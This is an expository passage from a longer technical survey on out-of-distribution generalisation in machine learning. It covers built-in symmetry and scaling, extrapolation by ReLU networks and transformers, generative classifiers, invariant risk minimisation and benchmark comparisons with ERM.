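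That advantage may be smaller in practice. Two networks with the same nominal FLOPs could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant one used the hardware less efficiently.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) measured training time as well as FLOPs. They trained networks to predict energies and forces in 34 million molecules, with about 920 million atoms in total, and kept each model small enough to fit on a single 40 GB GPU. The error again fell as a power of the computation, $C^{-\gamma}$, but this time $\gamma$ depended on the architecture. The last column of the table follows from $\gamma$, since halving the error takes $2^{1/\gamma}$ times as much computation.

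| Network | Treatment of rotation | Exponent $\gamma$ | Computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | Nothing built in | 0.142 | 132 times as much |
| MC-EGNN | Uses vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Uses more detailed geometric quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

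Augmentation didn't raise the exponent above 0.14. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the MPNN on 1% of the data for 100 passes, it overfitted, and adding rotated copies only restored the exponent to that value. Adding a penalty for wrong predictions on five rotated copies of each molecule left the exponent unchanged and took six times as much computation per example.

These results suggest that the advantage of structure grows with scale, whereas Brehmer and colleagues found it roughly constant. The tasks differ, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared networks that differ in more than their symmetry. Exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40 even among the last three networks in the table, which all take rotation into account. These networks also differ in how they represent the geometry of a molecule, which seems to matter a great deal.

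*Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, similarly argues that a well-known thousandfold saving in data doesn't measure the benefit of symmetry alone. The NequIP network matched or exceeded the accuracy of an earlier model for water and ice with 133 training configurations instead of 133,500. This was the best case on a single system and applied only to forces. The two models also had different architectures, and nearly all competitive models of this kind already account for rotational symmetry.

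Both scaling studies used test data from the same source as the training data. They show that built-in structure can reduce the data and computation a model needs, but they don't test whether it helps when something other than orientation changes.

### Straight lines outside the data

Symmetry helps with factors that have no effect on the answer or change it in a known way. But many factors affect the answer, and a developer may need predictions for values beyond the training range. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) examined how networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type of unit, behave beyond that range.

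A ReLU outputs $\max(0, w \cdot x + b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are numbers set by training. Suppose the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction $v$, so that $x = tv$ with $t$ increasing. The unit's output is then

$$\max(0,\; t\,(w \cdot v) + b)$$

which bends at most once. Past the bend, it is either zero or a straight line. A network with one layer of such units adds up their outputs, so its prediction is also a straight line once $t$ has passed the last bend. Deeper networks have more bends, but still a finite number.

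This argument doesn't establish how far out the last bend is. Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised two-layer network (infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps), the slope in each direction approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. In their experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside the training range.

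Suppose a developer trains such a network on $y = x^2$ with $x$ between −1 and 1. Many short line segments can approximate the curve closely inside this range, but the prediction continues as a straight line outside it. If that line has the curve's slope at $x = 1$, which is 2, the network predicts $2x - 1$, and its error is $(x-1)^2$.

| $x$ | Correct answer | Straight continuation | Linear model with $x^2$ as an input |
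|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | 100 |

A trained network might have a slightly different slope, but a parabola eventually grows faster than any straight line. More examples between −1 and 1 wouldn't help.

In the last column, the developer supplies $x^2$ as a second input. The target is now a linear function of the inputs, $y = 0 \cdot x + 1 \cdot x^2$, so ordinary linear regression can find it from a few examples.

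A ReLU network can represent the same function but may not learn it. Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough data, their idealised network learns a linear target everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. The pairs $(x, x^2)$ don't meet this condition, because the second number is never negative. They don't even cover the directions of the test inputs, because the only pairs of this form on the line through the origin and $(2, 4)$ are those two points.

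The developer can solve this by giving the network only $u = x^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}$ and training it to predict $y - \tfrac{1}{2}$. In training, $u$ ranges from $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}$, which covers both directions on a line, and the target is $u$ itself, so the theorem applies. For $x = 3$, the idealised network receives 8.5 and outputs 8.5, and the developer adds $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to get 9.

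The encoding works because the developer knows that the answer depends on $x^2$, for example from a law of physics. If the true function were $2(1 - \cos x)$, it would differ from $x^2$ by at most about 0.08 in the training range, which is easy to miss in noisy data. But at $x = 3$, the correct answer would be about 4 instead of 9.

Xu and colleagues found that the same principle explains some successes on harder tasks. One is finding the shortest path through a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links of various lengths. A classic algorithm repeats the step

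$$d_k(u) = \min_{v} \left[d_{k-1}(v) + w(v, u)\right]$$

where $d_k(u)$ is the shortest distance to node $u$ in at most $k$ links, $v$ ranges over its neighbours, and $w(v,u)$ is the length of the link between them. A graph neural network also updates each node from its neighbours. If its architecture takes the minimum, the trained part has to learn only the addition, which is linear. If the architecture adds up the neighbours' contributions, the trained part has to imitate the minimum, which isn't linear. Networks with the minimum built in extrapolated much better to new graphs.

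Changing the input encoding also helped in another task, predicting how objects move under gravity. Xu and colleagues calculated part of the gravitational formula for each pair of objects and gave the result to the network. This added no new information, but it made the remaining task nearly linear, and errors on unfamiliar masses and distances fell. Both changes made less difference inside the training range than outside it, so an ordinary test would understate their value.

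Building in the right structure doesn't remove the need for varied data. Networks with a built-in maximum operation still did worse at finding the largest number of links at any node if they had trained only on rings or ladders, where all or nearly all nodes have the same number of links. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a review, notes that such networks need less varied data than plain ones, but still need enough variety to identify the correct linear functions.

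### Longer inputs than in training

For language models, the best-studied kind of extrapolation is length generalisation, from short training sequences to longer ones. Scale alone often isn't enough to achieve it. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but couldn't add 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers did generalise to 60-digit ones, but beyond some point, adding more examples made little difference.

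Whether transformers generalise to longer inputs depends strongly on the task. Researchers use C-RASP, a simple programming language based on counting, to describe the tasks on which transformers tend to succeed. For example, a C-RASP program can decide whether a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s by comparing two counts, which works at any length. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that an idealised learner biased towards simple models eventually generalises to longer inputs if the task has a C-RASP program. Experiments have mostly matched this prediction.

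*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) cites evidence that transformers can copy strings longer than those they trained on if no symbol repeats, but fail if some do. If every symbol is different, a model can find the symbol it has just written in the original string and output the one after it. If the string contains "b" twice, followed by different symbols, the model also has to keep track of its position.

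Transformers usually get information about each token's place in the sequence from a position encoding. Whether this helps depends on the task. According to *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), models without any position encoding are guaranteed to generalise, under idealised assumptions, if the program never uses positions. If the program uses local relations, such as which token comes just before another, the guarantee requires absolute encodings, which represent each token's numbered position. Two popular alternatives, RoPE and ALiBi, don't seem to remove the limits, because the same kind of counting program can describe models that use them.

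The guarantee holds only once the training sequences are long enough, so a developer would also want to know what length is sufficient. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate this from the size of the program, even for transformers with two layers. If two programs of that size differ, they must differ on some string within the sufficient length. A developer who could calculate that length could therefore check whether any two programs always agree by trying every string up to it. The proof shows that no algorithm can do this check in general, because it would also solve a problem about equations in whole numbers that no algorithm can solve.

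For transformers with fixed numerical precision, as on real computers, a sufficient length does exist. It grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case this growth is unavoidable. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this result doesn't mean that typical tasks are that hard. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gives exponentially better bounds on the number of samples for two restricted versions of C-RASP, and notes that in experiments transformers often generalise to longer inputs rather quickly.

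The training task can also affect the result. Li and Cotterell suggested in 2025 that transformers consistently fail on all but a narrow class of regular languages (patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check). *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports success on many languages outside that class. The earlier study tested only three of the relevant languages and trained models to classify whole strings, while the newer one trained them to predict the next symbol.

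### Changing the format of the reasoning

A model can also write out intermediate steps before its answer, which is called chain of thought. In principle, this lets a transformer carry out any computation. However, in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove that with standard position encodings and a fixed vocabulary, length generalisation is guaranteed only for problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. Most researchers believe that evaluating logical formulas and tracking objects through a series of rearrangements lie outside this class.

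The difficulty comes from finding information in a long text. Suppose a model records each new value of a variable that starts at 0, and writes "1, 0, 1". To find the current value, it has to identify the last entry, which becomes harder as the text grows. Kraus and colleagues have it record changes instead, such as "0 to 1, 1 to 0, 0 to 1". The model can then count that the variable has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so its value must be 1, without knowing which entry came last.

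Their other change is to label each place in the input with a unique marker, called a signpost token, and repeat the marker whenever the reasoning refers to that place. The model can then find the place by matching markers. Earlier researchers had used similar "index hints". Kraus and colleagues prove that, with both changes and an unlimited supply of markers, a transformer can learn to carry out any computation in a way that generalises to longer inputs.

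The proof relies on a symmetry. It assumes that the model compares markers without regard to which ones they are, so swapping one set for another doesn't change the reasoning. A marker that was rare or absent in training can then work as well as a familiar one.

Transformers trained from scratch with ordinary chains of thought failed to generalise to longer inputs on three tasks: deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s, evaluating logical formulas, and tracking rearrangements. Adding signposts and change records to the chains of thought improved the results, and also helped when Kraus and colleagues prompted existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Other researchers have improved length generalisation with padding, restructured intermediate steps and specialised position encodings, but the gains depend heavily on the exact format.

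These formats require knowing how to solve the problem. For logical formulas, for example, Kraus and colleagues put the signposts in the order one would evaluate the parts. The developer therefore supplies some of the algorithm, much as supplying $x^2$ gives the network the hard part of the parabola.

### Symbols and relations

Neurosymbolic systems go further and leave some of the computation to explicit rules. For example, a neural network could identify the digits in two handwritten numbers, and an ordinary program could add the numbers. There are about $10^{40}$ pairs of 20-digit numbers, but the network needs to recognise only ten digits in varied handwriting.

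*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) cites encouraging results from structured tasks. Systems trained on small sorting and graph problems could handle larger ones. Training a network together with symbolic rules also improved generalisation to longer sums and to Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more disks.

The rules help only if the network's symbols mean what the developer intended. Suppose a network is shown three images of digits and trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0. Similarly, a driving system that has to stop for pedestrians and red lights could confuse the two and still stop correctly every time. The mistake would matter if the developer reused the system in an ambulance, which may pass a red light but must not hit a pedestrian.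 Exact symbolic reasoning can also be very slow, because it may have to consider an enormous number of possible assignments.

Knowing the objects and their relations isn't enough to predict new combinations either. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) prove in *Relational Structural Causal Models* that for any process that generates a set of scenes, another process produces the same data for those scenes but different data for an unseen arrangement of objects.

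In one example, a car should brake if a signal tells pedestrians to walk, but drivers do the opposite 20% of the time. Every car in the training data responds to at most one signal, so the data fit both "brake if any signal says walk" and "brake if an odd number of signals say walk". If two signals control a car, both say "walk", and nobody is crossing, the car brakes with a probability of 80% under the first rule and 20% under the second.

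Ejaz and Bareinboim avoid the problem by assuming a causal graph, which specifies what can influence what. Such a graph can show which predictions carry over from the observed scenes to a new one. On simulated traffic with varying numbers of cars, signals and pedestrians, their networks did better than networks without relational structure.

### Modelling the input as well as the label

The structures described so far require knowledge of a particular task. A developer can also build a broader assumption into the training objective. For example, some objectives penalise differences between domains, and generative classifiers learn what the inputs in each class look like.

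An ordinary classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of an image given a label, and chooses the label with the largest value of

$$p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

An ordinary classifier that can rely on a spurious correlation, such as the one between coyotes and scrub, may learn little about the animal itself. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, including the coyote.

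In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared the two approaches on five datasets. They trained the classifiers from scratch, using diffusion models for images and small language models for text. The table gives accuracy in percent. Depending on the dataset, the shifted result is the accuracy on a new domain, the worst group of examples, or the worst group in a new domain.

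| Dataset | ERM, ordinary test | Generative, ordinary test | ERM, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from a new hospital) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

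The generative classifiers did better under every shift. On CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon17, they had effective robustness, meaning they were more accurate under shift than ordinary classifiers with similar accuracy on the ordinary test. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they were more accurate on both the ordinary and shifted tests, but the relationship between the two scores was the same as for ordinary classifiers. The improvement on CivilComments came with a loss of almost 11 points on the ordinary test.

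Model size doesn't seem to explain the gains. The image generators had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million in the smallest ordinary classifier, but larger ordinary classifiers brought little or no improvement. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier with the same architecture and size as the generative one, and it scored only 35.7% on the worst group.

Larger generative classifiers did better on FMoW and CivilComments, but on Camelyon17 a model 5.5 times as large was less accurate at the new hospital. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to overfitting on limited training data.

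The approach relies on the relevant features being more consistent than the misleading ones. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, a simple generative classifier ignored a misleading feature when the relevant feature varied little within each class. When the relevant feature was made four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one on both ordinary and shifted data. Similarly, if coyotes varied a lot in appearance while scrub always looked the same, a generative classifier could rely on the scrub.

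Several of these datasets contain a few examples of the difficult combinations, such as blond men in CelebA. Good results there show that a model can make better use of limited examples, but not that it can do without them. The method also takes a lot of computation. For three of the image datasets, Li and colleagues ran the network 100 times for each possible label. With 182 species, that would take 18,200 runs per photograph.

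### The dispute over hand-built structure

Many researchers doubt that designing such structure is worth the effort, a view best known from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". As Ngo and Ravanbakhsh summarise it, hand-built assumptions often lose in the long run because models can learn the same structure themselves at larger scale. Brehmer and colleagues mention prominent models of protein folding and molecular shapes whose developers chose augmentation over equivariant architectures. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* found that model size, the amount of data or the training method could affect learned equivariance more than the architecture did.

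This argument is strongest when the missing examples are easy to produce. A developer can rotate a molecule in software as often as needed, so a large network can be trained on every orientation. Even then, results vary. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) reports that, with augmentation alone, larger models did worse than smaller ones. A training objective that encouraged equivariance inside the network worked better, even though the symmetry was not built into the architecture.

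Scale helps less when nobody can produce the missing examples. Training a ReLU network on more data between −1 and 1 doesn't make it follow a parabola at 10, and more scenes with one signal don't show how drivers respond to two. In those cases, the developer has to add an assumption or collect a new kind of data.

But if an assumption built into the model is wrong, more data may not correct it. A classifier that is exactly invariant under all rotations can't tell a 6 from a 9 if one is the other turned upside down, however many examples it sees. Even a useful symmetry can reduce accuracy on the training distribution. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) compares two versions of a learned method for sampling from probability distributions, one of which is equivariant to changes of scale. The equivariant version generalised better to modified distributions but was somewhat less accurate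 on the family it had trained on. This is probably because the other version learned which scales were typical of that family, which helped until the scales changed.

A developer can test some assumptions by holding out data from the edge of the training range. Suppose the true function is $2(1 - \cos x)$ and the developer fits a multiple of $x^2$ to data between −0.5 and 0.5. At $x = 1$, the prediction is about 0.07 too high, which sufficiently precise measurements would reveal. At $x = 3$, it is almost 5 too high.

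## Under what assumptions is accuracy on unseen distributions guaranteed?

Holding out data from the edge of the training range can expose a bad assumption, but it can't show how a model will perform on a distribution that nobody has sampled. For that, a developer needs a theorem that bounds the error when the new distribution is related to the training data in a specified way. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that any such guarantee must assume some relation. Researchers have proved several of these results, with very different conditions on the data.

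### New hospitals from the same population

Suppose a developer chooses $n$ hospitals at random from all those in a country and collects $m$ scans from each. Any other hospital in the country is then a further draw from the same population, just as a new scan is a further draw from one hospital. Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, measure a model $f$ in this setting by its transfer risk,

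$$R_{\mathcal{P}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[R_P(f)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the population of hospitals and $R_P(f)$ is the model's risk at hospital $P$. They assume covariate shift, so the same scan has the same correct diagnosis everywhere. For typical classes of models, the transfer risk of ERM then exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

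The $1/\sqrt{mn}$ term comes from overfitting to particular scans, and the $1/\sqrt{n}$ term from overfitting to particular hospitals. Collecting more scans from the same hospitals shrinks only the first term. The table shows three ways to collect five million scans.

| Hospitals | Scans from each | Term for scans | Term for hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.0004 | 0.14 |
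| 500 | 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.045 |

The bound multiplies these figures by constants that depend on the model, so they aren't error rates. But they show that even a million scans from each hospital can't make up for having only five hospitals. Suppose one hospital in ten has a make of scanner on which the model performs poorly. The chance that five random hospitals include none of these is $0.9^5$, or 59%, however many scans each one supplies. With fifty hospitals it is 0.5%.

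Gouk and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm's worst-case excess risk shrinks faster than that of ERM. Their proof uses an extreme case in which each hospital has only one scan and supplies $m$ copies of it, so $n$ hospitals provide only $n$ different examples. They advise developers who can assume only covariate shift to prefer simpler models than they would for new scans from familiar hospitals.

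Fewer domains are enough if they are known to be similar. Suppose no input is more than $\rho$ times as likely at one hospital as at another. If $\rho$ is 3, a model with a 1% error at one hospital has an error of at most 3% at any other. A large sample from a single hospital can then be enough, provided the model class contains the correct rule. The guarantee weakens as $\rho$ grows. In the earlier example, where rare situations rose from 1% of cases to 30%, $\rho$ was 30, so a 1% error would guarantee only an error of at most 30%. If some inputs occur at only one hospital, no finite $\rho$ exists.

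A low transfer risk can also hide very bad results at some hospitals. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) therefore requires an error below a threshold $\tau$ in nearly every domain. In its toy example, one rule has an error of 30% in every domain, while another has no errors in half the domains and 50% in the rest. ERM picks the second rule because its average error is lower, at 25%, although in half the domains it may be no better than random guessing.

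Their learner instead picks the rule whose error in its worst training domain is lowest. If some available rule stays far enough below $\tau$ everywhere, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new domains in which the chosen rule exceeds $\tau$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $d$ is the "domain shattering dimension", the largest number of domains that the available rules can split in every possible way into those where a rule does well and those where it does badly. If all the domains are similar enough, $d$ is 1. Dwork and colleagues don't assume covariate shift or any other relation between domains, but they need a single rule that does well in all of them. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so the number of domains again limits what any learner can do.

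Random sampling is probably the condition that most often fails in practice. Developers usually work with whichever hospitals agree to share data, so the theorem covers other hospitals of that kind but not a rural clinic with old equipment. Two hundred cameras that one team placed along the roads of one park may provide only as much information as a handful of independent draws. The theorem also doesn't cover a scanner released next year, because that scanner isn't in the population being sampled.

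### Shifts from a known class of transformations

Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, start from a single training distribution $D$ and a set $\mathcal{T}$ of transformations. Each transformation turns $D$ into a distribution that the model might meet, and none of them changes a correct label. The learner picks the rule that does best under the transformation that is worst for it:

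$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_{h \in H}\; \max_{T \in \mathcal{T}}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[h(T(x_i)) \neq y_i\right]$$

With enough examples, the error of $\hat{h}$ under every transformation in the set is within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case error that any rule in $H$ can achieve. The number of examples needed is of the order of

$$\frac{\text{VC}(H \circ \mathcal{T}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

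where $H \circ \mathcal{T}$ contains every rule that first applies a transformation and then a member of $H$. The number of domains doesn't appear. Photographs from one camera could be enough, because the developer's knowledge of the possible changes takes the place of the other cameras.

For linear transformations, which Montasser and colleagues say include rotations, shifts and masking, this robustness may need no extra examples. If a model starts by applying a linear map to the image, rotating the image beforehand has the same effect as using a different linear map. The combined class is therefore no more flexible than $H$. The argument assumes the model can use any linear map, so it suits a fully connected network better than a convolutional one. With other transformations, a class with a VC dimension of 1 can produce a combined class with an arbitrarily large VC dimension, and a learner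 that must return a rule from $H$ then needs correspondingly many examples.

If some rule makes no mistakes under any transformation, data augmentation followed by ERM is enough. Otherwise, augmentation minimises the average error over the transformations, which may leave the error high on one of them. Montasser and colleagues propose an alternative that runs ERM repeatedly and, after each run, gives more weight to the transformations on which the latest model did badly. The proof requires $8 \ln|\mathcal{T}| / \varepsilon^2$ runs. With 100 transformations and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, that is about 3,700 runs, which few developers of large networks could carry out.

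This method also needs a finite set of transformations. Suppose the only training input is the number 5, labelled "no", and the transformations add 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. A learner that tries only the first thousand could return the rule "no up to 1,005, yes above", which is wrong for every number the remaining transformations produce.

Making the set of transformations as large as possible is also risky, because a single transformation under which every rule has a high error can make the guarantee useless for the others. In one example, a rule has errors of 1%, 1% and 49% under three transformations, while another has 49% under all three. Their worst-case errors are equal, so the learner may return the second rule. Montasser and colleagues suggest looking instead for a rule with a low error under as many transformations as possible.

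They also note that, under mild conditions, some transformation can turn any distribution of numerical inputs into any other, so in principle the framework covers every covariate shift. But the guarantee is only informative if the set of transformations is small enough for one rule to do well under all of them. If the ecologists list only rotations and brightness changes, and the new site differs in vegetation, the theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy there.

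### A relation that stays the same

The ecologists can't write down a transformation that turns one forest into another, but they may believe that an animal's shape indicates its species everywhere, while the link between species and background varies from site to site. In 2019, Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method meant to find the stable relation by comparing domains instead of pooling their data.

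IRM looks for a representation $\Phi$ for which the same classifier $\hat\beta$ is the best possible one in every training domain $e$:

$$\min_{\Phi, \hat\beta}\; \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} R^e(\Phi, \hat\beta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\beta \in \arg\min_{\beta} R^e(\Phi, \beta) \;\text{ for every } e$$

where $E$ is the number of training domains. Take the coloured digits from the earlier experiment, in which colour matched the label 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other. If the representation includes colour, the best classifier for the first domain relies on it more heavily than the best classifier for the second, so no single classifier is best in both. Shape predicts the label equally well in both domains, and a representation of shape alone passes the test. Because the constraint is hard to enforce exactly, the practical version adds a penalty that grows as $\hat\beta$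 gets further from the best classifier for each domain.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) models each input as a combination of invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between domains. Even with unlimited data from each domain and everything linear, invariant risk minimization (IRM) is guaranteed to find the best invariant predictor only if the number of domains, $E$, is greater than $d_e$. With $d_e$ or fewer domains, its best solution generally uses environmental features.

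This example shows how they pass the test. Suppose a picture has two environmental features, the amount of scrub and the brightness. The table gives their averages for coyotes. Other animals are equally common and have the opposite averages, and each feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A third feature, shape, averages 1 for coyotes and −1 for other animals at every site.

| | Site 1 (training) | Site 2 (training) | Site 3 (new) |
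|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Brightness | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Scrub plus brightness | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Accuracy using shape | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Accuracy using shape and the sum | 99% | 99% | 7% |

Scrub alone fails the test, and so does brightness, but their sum has the same relation to the label at both training sites. IRM would select the sum because it passes the test and raises training accuracy from 84% to 99%. With a third training site, the sum would normally fail, because that site's two averages are unlikely to add up to 3 as well. Each additional domain rules out roughly one such combination. Two environmental features are easy to handle, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental features than a developer has domains.

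In the non-linear case, even a condition on the number of features gives no guarantee. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features for inputs that resemble the training data and the ERM solution for all others. With 100 environmental features and one choice of settings, it differs from the ideal predictor on at most about four training inputs in a million, so the penalty is almost the same for both. In a domain far enough from all the training domains, it behaves like ERM on nearly every input. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is reversed strongly enough there, its error can exceed 97%.

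The theorem removes the guarantee by showing that IRM's objective can't exclude such a predictor, though it doesn't show that training will find one. Accuracy would be assured if the training domains roughly covered the space of possible domains, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM should then do equally well.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can miss natural invariances even in simple problems much like those that motivated it, and can generalise worse than ERM. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) measures where several algorithms fail. On coloured digits, most of them learned representations that were invariant across the training domains but not in the unseen one, much as the non-linear theorem would suggest. On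 the Camelyon17 tissue images, greater invariance was associated with less useful representations of the unseen hospitals.

All this assumes that a stable relation exists. If the classifier relies on brown fur to recognise hares, and hares turn white in winter, that relation will fail in winter even if it holds at every summer site in the training data.

### Specialised algorithms and ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, later built DomainBed, a benchmark that compares such algorithms under equal conditions. In 2020, they reported that no algorithm beat carefully tuned ERM by a significant margin. Their ERM baseline was also better on average than all previously published results.

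The results for PACS are typical. This dataset contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and an algorithm trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. ERM averages 85.5% accuracy, IRM 83.5% and GroupDRO, which concentrates on the worst training domain, 84.4%. CORAL, which aligns the statistics of representations across domains, is slightly ahead of ERM at 86.2%. A table in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) still uses these figures as baselines.

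Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ways of choosing a model's settings, and found that using validation data from the training domains generally worked better than holding out a whole domain. With only three domains to train on, holding one out removes a third of them. An ecologist with 200 cameras can spare several, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to hold back a few.

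Newer papers do report gains, but these are hard to distinguish from differences in tuning. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) claims to beat the previous best results by 0.7 points on PACS and 1.8 on TerraIncognita, a benchmark made from Beery and colleagues' camera-trap photographs. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran ERM and IB-ERM, a variant of ERM that limits the information in the representation, on TerraIncognita, which gives a sense of how much such numbers can vary.

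| | ERM | IB-ERM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier published accuracy | 46.1% | 56.4% | 10.3 points |
| Accuracy when rerun in 2026 | 49.0% | 50.3% | 1.3 points |

The ERM baseline alone rose by 2.9 points, more than the 2025 paper's claimed gain on the same benchmark. On OfficeHome, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles, the rerun ERM scored higher, at 67.1% against 65.6%.

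*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the strength of pooled ERM a persistent puzzle and cites a 2025 study in which ERM++, a better-tuned version of ERM, beat all recent methods on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the 2020 finding as motivation for a similar check on models that combine several types of data. As of 2026, ERM and newer algorithms remain close, and a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that a new algorithm is better unless the same researchers tuned ERM equally well.

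The small number of training domains explains part of the puzzle. TerraIncognita has four camera locations, so each model trains on three. That is very few for a bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training domains, and far fewer than IRM is likely to need. Gouk and colleagues argue that an algorithm can do substantially better than ERM only by exploiting an extra assumption, such as an invariance built into the model.

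*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* proves that under posterior drift, another name for concept shift between domains, a learner that uses information about the domain can do strictly better than pooled ERM. For example, a system that interprets regional words for soft drinks would benefit from knowing the speaker's region.

### What robustness to interventions requires

The theorems so far start from an assumption and derive a guarantee. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, 2024) works in the other direction. It proves that an agent whose decisions are close to optimal under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The shifts are interventions, meaning changes made to particular variables from outside the system, as when rangers clear the scrub at a site. A causal model specifies which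 variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. The closer the agent's decisions are to optimal, the more accurate its model, and a perfect agent's model is exact.

The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. As a simplified illustration, suppose an agent has to answer "coyote" or "not coyote" for an animal it can't see clearly, and that the animal is a coyote with a probability $p$ that an observer wants to find out. The observer replaces the animal with a hare in a share $q$ of cases, and the agent takes this into account. The best answer is "coyote" as long as

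$$(1-q)\,p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the agent switches to "not coyote" when $q$ reaches one third, the observer can infer that $p$ is 0.75. By repeating this with different interventions, the observer can work out how each relevant variable responds to the others. An agent that makes nearly the right choice every time must therefore have this information in some form, even if nobody designed it to represent causes.

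Data from an undisturbed environment usually fits several causal models. Coyotes may be common in scrub because they hunt there, or because both coyotes and scrub thrive where there is little farming. If the data doesn't record farming, photographs from untouched sites look the same in either case. But if rangers clear the scrub, the coyotes leave in the first case and stay in the second. To predict whether they will leave, a learner needs data from sites where somebody cleared the scrub, or a causal assumption that rules out one of the explanations, like the graphs that Ejaz and Bareinboim use.

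The theorem applies only to agents that make good decisions under a very wide range of interventions, so a classifier that only has to cope with new lighting can do without a model of farming and scrub. The main result also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its success, such as naming an animal in a photograph, and so excludes tasks like managing a nature reserve. The theorem doesn't provide a training method, but it does rule out an agent that handles that whole range of interventions well by relying on correlations alone.

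### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

If developers can't justify any of these assumptions, they can pursue the more modest aim of having the model detect unfamiliar inputs and abstain, for example by passing the photograph to a person. Detecting these inputs, known as out-of-distribution detection, seems easier than classifying them correctly, but it also requires assumptions.

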